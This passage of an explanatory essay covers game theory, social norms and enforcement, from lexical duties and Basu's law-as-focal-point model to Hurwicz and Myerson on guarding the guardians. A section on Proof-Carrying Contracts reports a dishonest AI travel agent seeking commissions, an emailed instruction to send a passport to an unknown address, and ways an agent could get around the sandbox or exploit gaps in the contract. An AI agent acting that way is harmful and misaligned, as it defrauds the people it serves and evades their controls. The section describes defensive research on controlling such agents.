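which means that the probability of a breach, 1 − *p*, equals 3/(10 + *w*). This is the largest risk of a breach that the agent will accept in order to get 10 instead of 7. It is about 23% when *w* is 3 and 0.3% when *w* is 990. It keeps shrinking as *w* grows, but for a finite *w* it never reaches zero. For an absolute duty it has to be zero. But a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which the agent prefers to B, so no value of *p* makes it indifferent. No single scale of ordinary numbers can then represent its preferences among gambles.

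Such an agent is not obviously irrational. A lexical ranking can satisfy the other standard axioms, and its owner can state her preferences without contradicting herself. She does differ from most of us, since even people who call life priceless will drive across town for a cheaper television, which involves some risk of killing a pedestrian. Her ranking would rule out that trip and most other things she might want to do.

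Some defenders of absolute duties therefore allow a small risk. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him, and you don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose your absolute duty not to kill an innocent person applies only if the chance that he is innocent is at least 5%. Jackson and Smith object that such thresholds give conflicting verdicts. Imagine two skiers above two villages, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot each skier, considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or nearly 8%, so you may not shoot both.

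Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the related proposal that agents should ignore very small chances of violating a duty. The proposal makes absolute duties usable, but small chances add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk a million times has about a 63% chance of at least one breach.

Thresholds describe a recognisable kind of agent. Tippit reviews a model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which an activity brings the agent a benefit between 0 and 1 and may harm other people. Rabin's "preference agent" goes ahead if the benefit is at least as large as the probability of harm. His "rule agent" refuses whenever that probability is above a fixed threshold. If the benefit is 0.6, the probability of harm 0.5 and the threshold 0.1, the preference agent goes ahead and the rule agent refuses. The rule agent would still refuse if the benefit rose to 0.9.

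Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics using orthodox expected utility theory. The two might be compatible if gains have a ceiling. If nothing the agent could gain is worth more than 100 points, a *w* of 1,000 is enough to prevent every certain breach. Yet *w* is finite, so continuity holds, and a gain of 50 justifies any risk below 5%. This agent never knowingly breaks its duty, but it can still act when there is a small risk of a breach. A strict absolutist will object that it gambles with a duty it was supposed to place above any gain, but for most purposes that seems a smaller fault than being unable to act.

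### Principles about actions

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Following the Rules* (2008), thinks it is a mistake to look for duties among outcomes, because rules usually forbid actions. The standard model has beliefs about the state of the world and desires about outcomes. Heath adds principles that apply directly to actions. In the passages Tippit quotes, he pictures an agent pruning a decision tree. She first removes the branches she believes are impossible, then those that the prevailing norms forbid, and then takes the branch that leads to the outcome she most desires. This is close to Sen's account of self-imposed constraints.

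Heath also offers a formula. The value of an action *a* is

*v*(*a*) = *n*(*a*) + Σ *p*(*o*|*a*)*u*(*o*),

where *n*(*a*) measures how appropriate the action is according to the agent's principles. The sum is the usual expected utility, with the utility *u* of each outcome *o* multiplied by its probability if the agent does *a*. Tippit works through Heath's example of three actions:

| | Appropriateness | Expected utility | Total value |
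|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Action 2 | 6 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Going by her desires alone, the agent would choose action 3. Her principles reverse the order, and she chooses action 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the formula leads to the same choice as *w*, because a bonus for the right action has the same effect as an equal penalty for the wrong one. Suppose cooperating has an appropriateness of 3 and defecting has 0. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3 + 1 + 6*p* and defecting is worth 2 + 6*p*, so cooperating is better by two points. Subtracting a *w* of 3 from the defector's payoffs instead gives the same difference.

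Heath's pruned tree and his formula can also give different results. Once the agent has pruned a branch, she can't choose it, however much she wants to. Under the formula, she would choose action 3 if its expected utility rose from 5.8 to 14, even though its appropriateness is zero. Tippit objects that Heath's agents can't break their norms or feel guilty about doing so. That is true of the pruned tree, but the formula allows an agent to break a norm for a large enough gain.

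Attaching duties to actions avoids some of the trouble with risk. A speaker knows whether she believes what she is about to say, so she can follow a rule against lying without estimating any probabilities. The skier is still a problem, because you don't know what kind of action shooting him would be.

In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Joseph Mendola describes Heath's explanation of why a rational agent would have principles. Heath believes that humans have a "normative control system", a higher-order preference that gives social norms a certain weight against desires. It rests on an evolved tendency to do what others do and to punish those who don't, even at some disadvantage to oneself. Heath thinks that language developed from this tendency, and reasoning from language, so anyone able to ask whether it is rational to be moral must already follow norms and can't reason their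 way out of following them altogether.

Mendola doubts this. He has known people who were committed to principles of theoretical reasoning but not to the core of any morality. Heath might reply that morality is so much a part of social life that nobody can stand outside it, and that we can only revise it from within, one piece at a time. But even if that is true of people who grew up in a society, it doesn't show that reason requires them to keep their promises. If Heath is right about reasoning, it follows only that following a rule can't be irrational in itself, because reasoning partly consists of following rules.

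### Behaviour or only its description

Dreier thinks there is nothing left to argue about when two moral theories agree on which acts are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards them as two notations for one view, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. But W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt held early in the twentieth century that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong, so an account that starts from the badness gets the explanation backwards. Tippit similarly argues that when two economic models fit the same choices, the more realistic one is likely to be closer to what causes the behaviour.

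The cause matters when circumstances change. Imagine three players who all cooperate with a cooperator in the standard example. Ann would feel guilty if she defected, and the guilt would lower her payoff by 3 points. Beth ranks any outcome in which she defects 3 points lower, whatever she feels. Clara doesn't consider defecting. An observer who saw them play only this game could not tell them apart. Now suppose that the temptation rises to 20, or that it stays at 8 and somebody offers them, for half a point, the pill that removes guilt.

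| | Temptation rises to 20 | Pill on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Defects (17 beats 7) | Takes it and defects (7.5 beats 7) |
| Beth | Defects (17 beats 7) | Refuses it and cooperates (7 beats 4.5) |
| Clara | Cooperates | Refuses it and cooperates |

The three descriptions are interchangeable only while the game stays the same. A theorist who knows the largest temptation Clara will ever meet can still reproduce her choices by giving her a *w* that exceeds it. But Clara doesn't weigh this *w* as a loss against her gains. The theorist chose its size to match the fact that she doesn't defect, so it can't be the reason she doesn't.

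## Constraints as options a player does not have

Clara never considers defecting, so a theorist could delete defection from her option set. The resulting model would predict her choices but misdescribe her situation, because nothing stops her from defecting. Deleting an option is accurate only for a player who can't take it, like the driver whose engine loses power at 100.

Removing an option can change the result of a game without changing what the players want. In the standard example, if neither player can defect, both get 7. If only player 1 cannot defect, player 2 defects and player 1 gets 1. The constraint does not make player 1 less rational, because theorists settle which actions are available before they ask which is best.

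For the same reason, a player neither accepts nor rejects a limit of this kind. A driver with the device in her engine does 100 whether she resents it or is glad of it. Her attitude matters only if she has some other choice to make, such as whether to disconnect it.

### When one player's options depend on another's

In the games so far, each player had a set of options fixed in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem* (2015), call this a serious limitation of Nash's framework. A supermarket shopper, for example, can buy only what she can afford, which depends on what her employer pays her and on prices that everyone's buying and selling helps to set. Gérard Debreu extended the definition of a game to such cases in *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952).

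Debreu starts with all the actions a player might ever be able to take. He adds a rule that picks out which of them are feasible, given what the other players do. A combination of actions is then an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Each player's action is feasible, given the other players' actions.
- No player can get a higher payoff by switching alone to another feasible action.

The second condition is Nash's, restricted to feasible actions. Theorists now call such a combination a generalised Nash equilibrium. In 1965 the mathematician J. B. Rosen analysed the case in which one joint constraint limits all the players.

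Debreu also proved that an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. These are roughly that players choose quantities from a bounded range without gaps, that payoffs change smoothly and have no separate peaks, and that the feasible range never disappears or jumps when others change their choices. As Dasgupta and Maskin explain, Debreu and Kenneth Arrow used this theorem to show that a competitive economy has prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

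Suppose that two firms each earn one point of profit per tonne they produce, and that a regulation caps their joint output at 10 tonnes. Each firm could make 10 tonnes by itself. If firm 2 makes *y* tonnes, firm 1's feasible outputs run from 0 to 10 − *y*, and the most profitable is 10 − *y*. The same reasoning applies to firm 2, so the firms are in equilibrium whenever their outputs add up to exactly 10. They might make 5 each, 9 and 1, or 10 and 0. In the 9 and 1 case, the firm that makes 1 tonne can't do better, because the other firm's 9 tonnes leave it no feasible output above 1.

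These firms stay within the cap only because the theorist has left out every way of breaking it. Suppose instead that the cap is written in a regulation but nobody punishes a breach. Each firm can then make up to 10 tonnes whatever the other does, and more output always means more profit, so making 10 tonnes is the dominant strategy. The earlier equilibria disappear, and in the only equilibrium of the new game total output is 20 tonnes, twice the cap.

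This second model is the wider game, which includes the moves that the official rules allow and those they forbid, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz called illegal. It still has limits, since neither factory can make 11 tonnes. But a theorist who wants to know whether a rational firm would keep to the cap has to analyse the wider game, because the narrower one assumes that the firm does.

Even when the cap is physical, the narrower model has no payoffs for choices that together exceed it. Suppose both firms send their output through a pipeline that carries 10 tonnes. They choose at the same time, so neither knows how much room the other will leave. If firm 1 sends 7 tonnes because it expects firm 2 to send 3, but firm 2 sends 5, the total is 12. A real pipeline would burst or back up, and the theorist would have to specify which happens.

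*Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) acknowledges that players may choose actions that are infeasible in combination. It notes the usual answers, which are that the players have an agreement, restrict themselves, or face outside enforcement such as regulation. It then sets the problem aside, as is standard in the field. That is reasonable when computing equilibria, but someone asking why agents comply can't take any of the three answers for granted.

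The difference matters in applied work too. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) models an automated car and another vehicle whose feasible moves depend on each other. Some constraints come from how vehicles move and the shape of the road, and others come from safety. A driver can't turn more sharply than the steering allows but can cut in too close. A planning system that treats both kinds as equally firm will predict that the other driver always leaves enough room.

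### Laws for robots

Computer scientists met the same problem with robots. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) mentions a plan to have about a hundred mobile robots in a new building at Stanford, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control them all, and the robots would waste much time if they had to negotiate at every encounter. The paper proposes "social laws", such as keeping to the right. Each programmer obeys the law and relies on the others to do the same.

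They tested the idea mathematically on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. Their first traffic law sends all robots along one winding route through every square. Robots that can't sense each other never collide under this law, but a robot may have to go round the whole grid to reach a nearby square, which takes about *n*² steps. Their second law is for robots that can detect others on adjacent squares. It creates one-way streets, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, and prescribes how to move within each block. If the robots are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n*. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, a trip of 1,000 steps then takes about 3,000, but could take up to a million under the first law.

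In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general definition, a constraint pairs an action with the condition under which the law forbids it, and a social law is a set of such constraints. They call a law useful if an agent always has a legal plan that is certain to take it from any important state to any other, whatever the others lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable, but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with.

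Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which roughly means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the problem can be solved quickly if few actions are possible in each state, the number of important states is fixed, and the plans that connect them are short and have predictable results. A slow search may still be acceptable, since the designers need to find the law only once, before the robots start.

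In this model, a forbidden action leads to no next state, so the law removes it from the robot's options, though a real robot can still drive on the left. Shoham and Tennenholtz explicitly assume that every agent obeys, and they end by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents.

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, points out that following some laws may be irrational when agents have different designers. He considers agents that judge each action by its worst possible result, given that the other agent obeys the law. A law is stable only if no forbidden action has a better worst case than the permitted ones. In the standard example, a law that tells both players to cooperate fails this test, because a player whose opponent obeys is guaranteed 7 by obeying and 8 by defecting. No stable law for that game guarantees both players more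 than 2.

Tennenholtz also shows that a law that leaves agents some freedom can be stable when no law that dictates every move would be. Suppose a repair robot scores 1 if it ends up at the same dock as a courier robot, and the courier scores 1 if they end up at different docks. Otherwise each scores 0, except that both score −5 if either blocks the road. If a law assigns each robot to one of two docks, one of them will score 0 and could score 1 by switching. A law that forbids only blocking the road is stable, because a robot that broke it would score −5.

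### A game about whether to comply

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) treats compliance as the players' choice. It models a system as a map of states with arrows between them, each arrow standing for something one agent can do. A normative system is a set of forbidden arrows, and it must leave at least one legal arrow out of every state. Each agent has a list of goals in order of importance, and its utility is the position of the highest goal that the system guarantees. Before the system starts running, each agent decides whether to comply. The theorist then deletes only the forbidden arrows of the agents that comply. An agent's payoff is the change in its utility compared with having no norm.

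In their example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or hand it over. Without a norm, each agent is guaranteed only that getting the resource later will always remain possible, since the other agent might hand it over. Under a norm that forbids keeping it, each agent can be certain of getting it again and again. If only one agent complies, the other still gets it again and again and can also keep it forever.

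| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 doesn't comply | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is nearly a prisoner's dilemma, except that an agent facing a non-complier gets 0 whether or not it complies. As a result, every cell in the table is an equilibrium except the one where both agents comply.

Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm individually rational if every agent is better off when all comply than when there is no norm. They call it a Nash implementation if it makes compliance by all an equilibrium. The norm against keeping the resource is individually rational but is not a Nash implementation. A computer can quickly check whether a given norm is a Nash implementation, but finding out whether a system has one is NP-complete, even with two agents. Finding out whether a system has an individually rational norm is NP-complete even with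 one agent. A norm is Pareto efficient, in their sense, if no other norm would make every agent better off. Checking whether a given norm is Pareto efficient is co-NP-complete, so a computer can quickly verify a "no" answer if it is given an example of a better norm.

A norm can be stable and still leave every agent worse off. One example is a norm that forbids both agents from ever handing over the resource. By the paper's figures, each agent's utility falls from 4 to 0 if both comply, because neither can be sure it will ever hold the resource. But an agent that breaks the norm alone gains nothing, because it needs the other agent to hand over the resource. Joint compliance is therefore an equilibrium, and the norm counts as a Nash implementation.

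The model also gives its agents only one chance to disobey. An agent that decides to comply loses its forbidden options for good, so it never has to resist breaking the norm later. This fits a robot whose programmer builds in the norm before switching it on, but not an agent that agrees to a rule and is later tempted to break it.

### Ticket barriers and ticket inspectors

A railway can deal with fare dodgers by installing barriers or by employing inspectors who fine them. Barriers are meant to make fare dodging impossible, an approach that researchers on multi-agent systems call regimentation. But a barrier removes the option only for passengers who can't jump over it.

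*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) argues that sanctions don't suit today's AI agents, because developers often create an agent for one task and then discard it. The paper proposes contracts that give each agent a budget of time, money, calls to outside services and tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). If the agent uses up any part of its budget, the system ends the run. But the paper notes that the system can count tokens only after the agent has used them, so the last step may exceed the limit. A few cents' worth of extra text hardly matters, but sending somebody's passport to a stranger in that last step would do serious harm.

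### Proof before action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a system that checks each action before it happens. Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, and the agency may have interests of its own. Both sides sign a contract in a formal language that a computer can process. It says that:

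- the agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees;
- it may send the passport only to the designated consulate;
- it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10;
- the agency receives €300, held in escrow, once there are bookings for all three nights and a visa;
- the family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or if 30 days pass.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good enough, so the parties also agree on a specific AI model and prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The contract treats whatever rating the model gives as true.

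The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the €300. To act in the outside world, the agent must request one of the tools listed in the contract and supply a mathematical proof. The Airlock derives what the agent must prove from the contract, a model of everything the tool might do, and the information the agent can see. The proof must show that the contract's limits will hold throughout the action in every case consistent with that information, allowing for changes while the Airlock checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise, it takes no action and returns an error message to the agent.

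Suppose the agent has committed €1,600 for the first two nights. It can prove that a booking of at most €400 keeps the total within the €2,000 limit. No correct proof exists for a €450 booking, because the total would exceed the limit. The agent can look for a cheaper hotel, and it can divide the €2,000 between the nights as it likes. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, so the Airlock only has to check it, which is easy.

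Ciliberto and colleagues describe a session with a dishonest agent. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later it reads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. When the agent tries to collect the €300 before the consulate has granted the visa, it can't prove that the work is complete. Once it can, the Airlock pays the agency, and the family can't withhold the money.

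The main theorem is that the contract's limits hold at every moment, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it offers. The contract starts only in a state that respects the limits. If the limits hold before an action, an accepted proof shows that they hold in every state the tool's model allows during it. As long as the model covers everything that can really happen, they still hold when the action ends. Between actions, the Airlock keeps the limits in force itself, ending the contract if necessary, so they also hold when the next action starts. Another theorem extends the result from the Airlock's records to the real world, and adds that the Airlock starts either the payment or the termination procedure by the deadline. The theorems don't guarantee that the agent will finish the job.

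These results depend on seven assumptions. The failures in the right-hand column are illustrations of what each one rules out.

| What has to be true | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only correct proofs. | A bug lets a false proof through. |
| The tools' models cover every change that can occur in the records. | The booking tool retries after a delay and commits the money twice. |
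| The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract within its limits and keeps it there. | The routine waits too long and misses the deadline. |
| The Airlock runs as designed. | Somebody changes the hotel after the check and before the booking. |
| The records stay true to the world. | A hotel charges a fee that the records don't show. |
| The limits in the contract are enough to protect what the parties care about. | The contract doesn't say which city the hotels should be in. |
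| The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock. | The agent has the family's card number and another connection to the internet. |

None of these assumptions is about what the agent wants, so the guarantee covers an agent that would gladly steal the passport as well as one that would never think of it. To that extent the contract works like the speed-limiting device, and it doesn't show whether the agent accepts the limits. The family and the agency, by contrast, can refuse to sign, and by signing they give up options of their own.

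In the wider game, each failure in the table is a possible way round the contract, and an agent that gains from a breach has a reason to look for one. Developers can strengthen some of the assumptions by ordinary engineering, such as keeping the proof checker small and cutting off the agent's other connections. The assumption that the contract protects what the parties care about is harder to secure, because an agent can exploit a gap in the contract without breaking any rule. If the agency knows of a dirty hotel with flattering photos and paid-for reviews, the hotel's rating may well be 8, and the agent can then prove that the booking is allowed. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise this danger and note that no contract specifies everything the parties care about.

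So far the method covers only one agent under one contract. To apply it to the two firms, someone would have to put both factories behind one Airlock or give each firm a fixed quota, such as 5 tonnes. Neither firm would have a reason to agree to that quota, since each earns 10 without the cap and would earn 5 with it.

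## Sanctions, and who enforces them

A fine could make the two firms keep to their quotas. Suppose each may produce 5 tonnes, and a regulator fines them two points for every tonne above that. An extra tonne earns only one point, so each firm stops at 5. But if the regulator detects only 40% of the extra tonnes, the expected fine is 0.8 points a tonne, and each firm produces all it can.

The economist Gary Becker gave this theory of deterrence its modern form in 1968. An agent that cares only about average results breaks a rule if the gain exceeds *pF*, where *p* is the probability of punishment and *F* is its size. If an illegal coal mine would make a profit of 100 and the fine is 300, mining pays unless the chance of getting caught is at least one in three. A government can save on inspectors by raising the fine, but only up to a point. LSE's *The Amartya Sen Lecture 2015* (2015), a report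 on a talk by Basu, notes that many offenders couldn't pay a very large fine.

Basu applies a fine of 2 to anyone who defects in the standard example.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 7, 7 | 1, 6 |
| Player 1 defects | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

The 2-point fine makes cooperation the dominant strategy, just as guilt worth 2 points would. Defecting brings one extra point, so the fine deters it whenever the chance of punishment is above one half.

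Unlike guilt, a fine works only if someone collects it. A player who cooperates only because of the fine will defect when nobody enforces it, like a driver who speeds up when the cameras stop working.

### When a fine becomes a price

Deterrence theory assumes that a new sanction leaves everything else unchanged. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when some parents picked up their children late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late, which they added to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The other four centres never had a fine. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine without giving a reason, and the researchers kept counting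 for four more weeks.

| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Staff recorded every late arrival, so parents could not have expected to go unnoticed.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One assumes only that parents are selfish and rational. The contract gave the closing time but not the consequences of missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents could infer from the fine that the manager was lenient and would do nothing worse than charge them 10 shekels. They still knew this after the fine ended, which explains why they went on coming late.

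The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. If so, the fine worked like the pill that removes guilt, because parents who had paid no longer felt bad about being late. This explanation fits the last four weeks less well, because the extra time was free again. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, that what has once been for sale remains a commodity. They conclude that they can't decide between the two explanations from their data.

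The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe, according to the blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, which quotes him. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes a repeat of the experiment with some changes he had suggested. It again used ten centres and a fine of 10 shekels, but recorded each family separately. Lateness rose again in the centres with the fine and rose further once the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. In online surveys describing a similar situation, however, people said that a fine would make them come late less often, and that they would go back to their old habits when it ended.

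These findings are consistent with deterrence. The fine was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have worked. But a small sanction can be worse than none if people previously followed the rule because they respected it or were unsure what would happen if they broke it.

### Ink on paper

A fine changes payoffs only if somebody collects it. Basu criticizes traditional law and economics for leaving the police and courts out of the game and treating them as robots that carry out whatever the statute requires. If they are players too, his objection that a statute is only ink on paper also applies to them.

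He therefore adds a police officer to the standard example. The two citizens choose whether to cooperate, and at the same time the officer chooses whether to enforce the law. If she enforces it, each defector loses 2 points. The payoffs below are in the order player 1, player 2, officer.

| | Officer doesn't enforce | Officer enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
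| Only player 2 cooperates | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the law-abiding equilibrium, both citizens cooperate and the officer enforces. A citizen who defected would drop from 7 to 6, and an officer who stopped enforcing would drop from 1 to 0. In the lawless equilibrium, both citizens defect and the officer doesn't enforce. A citizen who switched to cooperating, or an officer who switched to enforcing, would drop from 2 to 1. In each of the other six cells, at least one player gains by switching. In further equilibria, players choose at random, for example with the officer enforcing half the time.

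The citizens cooperate if they think the chance of enforcement is above one half and defect if they think it is below, as with the uncertain fine. The officer enforces if she thinks it more likely than not that both citizens will cooperate. A law against defecting changes no number in the table. Both equilibria existed before the law, and all it can do is lead everyone to expect the better one. Basu calls this making an outcome focal, after the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

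This also explains why some laws fail. If the behaviour they prescribe is not an equilibrium, or if nobody believes others will change, people go on as before. According to Basu, 54% of the grain in India's subsidised food programme did not reach its intended recipients in 2004–05, and 44% did not three years later.

Ana Odorović, a legal scholar who reviewed Basu's book, asks why the officer would ever enforce the law. If a superior would punish her for looking away, the payoff table should include that punishment. It is hard to see why a superior would punish her for ignoring an act that no law forbids, so the law seems to change the payoffs after all. Basu could reply that the superior's reaction also depends on expectations, and that people could in principle have the same expectations without a statute. His book later models another game, between the officer and a magistrate. But the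 objection exposes a weakness in the three-player version, which becomes clear once the players no longer choose at the same time.

Suppose the officer sees what the citizens have done before she acts. If either has defected, she gets 1 for enforcing and 2 for looking away, so she looks away. She prefers enforcing only when both have cooperated and there is nobody to fine. The citizens can predict this, so her threat to fine defectors doesn't deter them. They face the original prisoner's dilemma and defect, which leaves only the lawless outcome.

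A public commitment by the officer before the citizens move doesn't help. She would get 1 by enforcing, because the citizens would cooperate, and 2 by not enforcing, because they would defect, so she would choose not to enforce. The law-abiding equilibrium is possible only if the officer decides without seeing the citizens' choices and already believes that they will obey, which is not how policing usually works.

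A superior could make the threat credible by taking 2 points from an officer who ignores a defection. The officer would then get 0 instead of 2 for looking away, so she would enforce. But the superior is also a player and needs a reason to impose the penalty.

### Guarding the guardians

Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes its title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to have guards watch a wife because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz calls the wider game, which includes illegal strategies as well as legal ones, the "true game". He denies that a Nash equilibrium of the legal game enforces itself, because a player who can't gain by switching to another legal strategy may still gain by switching to an illegal one.

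A strict standard of enforcement would require every illegal strategy to be worse than some legal one, whatever others do. Hurwicz thinks this is too strict, because even a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying when everybody else breaks the law. A weaker standard again raises Juvenal's question of who guards the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, but the number of people who can be employed as guards is limited.

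He describes several ways in which it can end. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and the power to discipline lower officials. Voters can dismiss a supervisor who tolerates corrupt inspectors, although the same inspectors police the voters. In one case he recounts, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials who hoped for promotion organised a sting. Finally, three guards can form a circle in which each watches the next.

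The circle works only if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, which Hurwicz assumes. Three guards who trust each other could instead divide the treasure. His intervenors are more relevant to the claim that game theory has no place for people who respect rules. He treats their integrity as part of their preferences, as other theorists treat duties, and thinks such people are rare but real. Yet he also insists that Juvenal would be wrong even if they did not exist, since voters and ambitious officials may enforce the rules out of self-interest.

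Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, defines the weaker standard precisely. He starts with a chess game in which either player could reach across the board and grab the other's king, but would lose the respect of people they want to keep playing with. He calls rules enforceable if each player's best actions are all legal whenever that player expects everyone else to act legally. In Basu's table, where all three players choose at once, a law that requires citizens to cooperate and the officer to enforce meets this definition, and so does a "law" that requires citizens to defect and the officer to look away.

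Myerson welcomes this. Anybody can write a constitution, but one text becomes the constitution because people expect each other to follow it and to treat the others as treason. Those expectations depend on culture and tradition. On this view, the constraint is external to each person, but nothing outside the population sustains it.

Officials still need an incentive to punish traitors. Following a 1974 model by Becker and George Stigler, Myerson calculates that an official must stand to lose at least the profit from abusing her power divided by the chance of discovery. If a bribe is worth 10 and one bribe in five is discovered, her future rewards must be worth at least 50. Powerful officials whose abuses are hard to detect must therefore be very well paid. The state could recover the cost by selling the office, or by holding a deposit that the official gets back if she retires with a clean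 record. But then the person who judges her would profit from convicting her, because he could keep the deposit and sell the office again.

In Myerson's model of a provincial governor, the ruler can't see corruption, only the crises that it makes more frequent. Suppose corruption would bring a governor 6 points a year and raise the expected number of crises from one a year to four. To deter her, the ruler must take away 6/(4 − 1) = 2 points of her promised reward after each crisis. He must also sometimes dismiss a governor after a crisis if she has little reward left to lose. The scheme gives governors no reason to be corrupt, so every governor he dismisses has behaved well. The ruler profits from dismissals, so governors need some protection against him.

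High officials get their assurance of fair treatment from each other. If the ruler has to hold trials in front of his other high officials, they can see whether he gives the accused a fair chance. If he cheats one of them, the rest stop trusting his promises and start abusing their power for personal gain. He has a reason to judge fairly because he needs them. Myerson thinks this is why rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils. The sanction on the ruler is the loss of a valuable relationship, which requires that he and his officials expect to keep dealing with each other.

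### Retaliation without a police force

Suppose the two players repeat the standard example indefinitely and each sees what the other did in every earlier round. Each cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. A point in the next round is worth a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of a point now. An impatient player has a low δ. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that there will be another round.

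If both players cooperate for ever, each gets

7 + 7δ + 7δ² + … = 7/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 8 once. Afterwards the other player always defects, so she can do no better than 2 a round. Her total is

8 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 7/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 7 ≥ 8 − 6δ, or

δ ≥ 1/6.

For general payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Two players who rolled a die after each round and continued only on a six would still have just enough reason to cooperate.

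The players would also carry out this threat, unlike the police officer's threat to fine. Once somebody has defected, each expects the other to keep defecting, and the best response to a defector is to defect. Neither gives up anything by punishing, so nobody has to make them do it. However, both would prefer to forget the defection and start again, and if they expect to do so every time, the threat won't deter them.

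Repeating the game can give the officer a reason to act as well, but not with Basu's payoffs. She gets 2 in the lawless equilibrium and 1 in the law-abiding one, so a collapse into lawlessness would reward her. Suppose each citizen pays her one point at the start of every round, and she still sees what they do before she acts. If a citizen refuses to pay, or if the officer ever ignores a defection, everyone expects lawlessness from then on and the payments stop.

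While the law holds, the officer gets 3 a round and each citizen gets 6. If a citizen defects and she fines him, she gets 3 in this and every later round. If she looks away, she gets 4 now and 2 in every later round. Looking away gains her one point now but loses her one in each later round, so she enforces the law if her δ is at least 1/2. The citizens keep paying her because lawlessness would leave them with 2 a round. They obey because she would fine them, and she fines them because they would stop paying her if she didn't, so no higher enforcer is needed.

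Repeated play supports far more than mutual cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because many game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Under this theorem, each set of average payoffs that the players could reach by moving among the four outcomes over time results from some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, provided each player gets more than it can guarantee itself and the players are patient enough. In the standard example, a player can guarantee itself 2 by always defecting.

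Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose player 2 always cooperates, player 1 defects every second round, and both defect permanently if either deviates from this pattern. Player 1 averages 7.5 a round and player 2 averages 4. Player 2 would prefer a better arrangement, but still does best to accept this one if δ is at least 1/2, since the alternative is 2 a round. Permanent defection from the start is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that self-interested players can keep to many different rules, but it doesn't predict which one they will follow. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, argues that a shared idea of justice can settle which equilibrium even selfish players choose, by making one the obvious choice.

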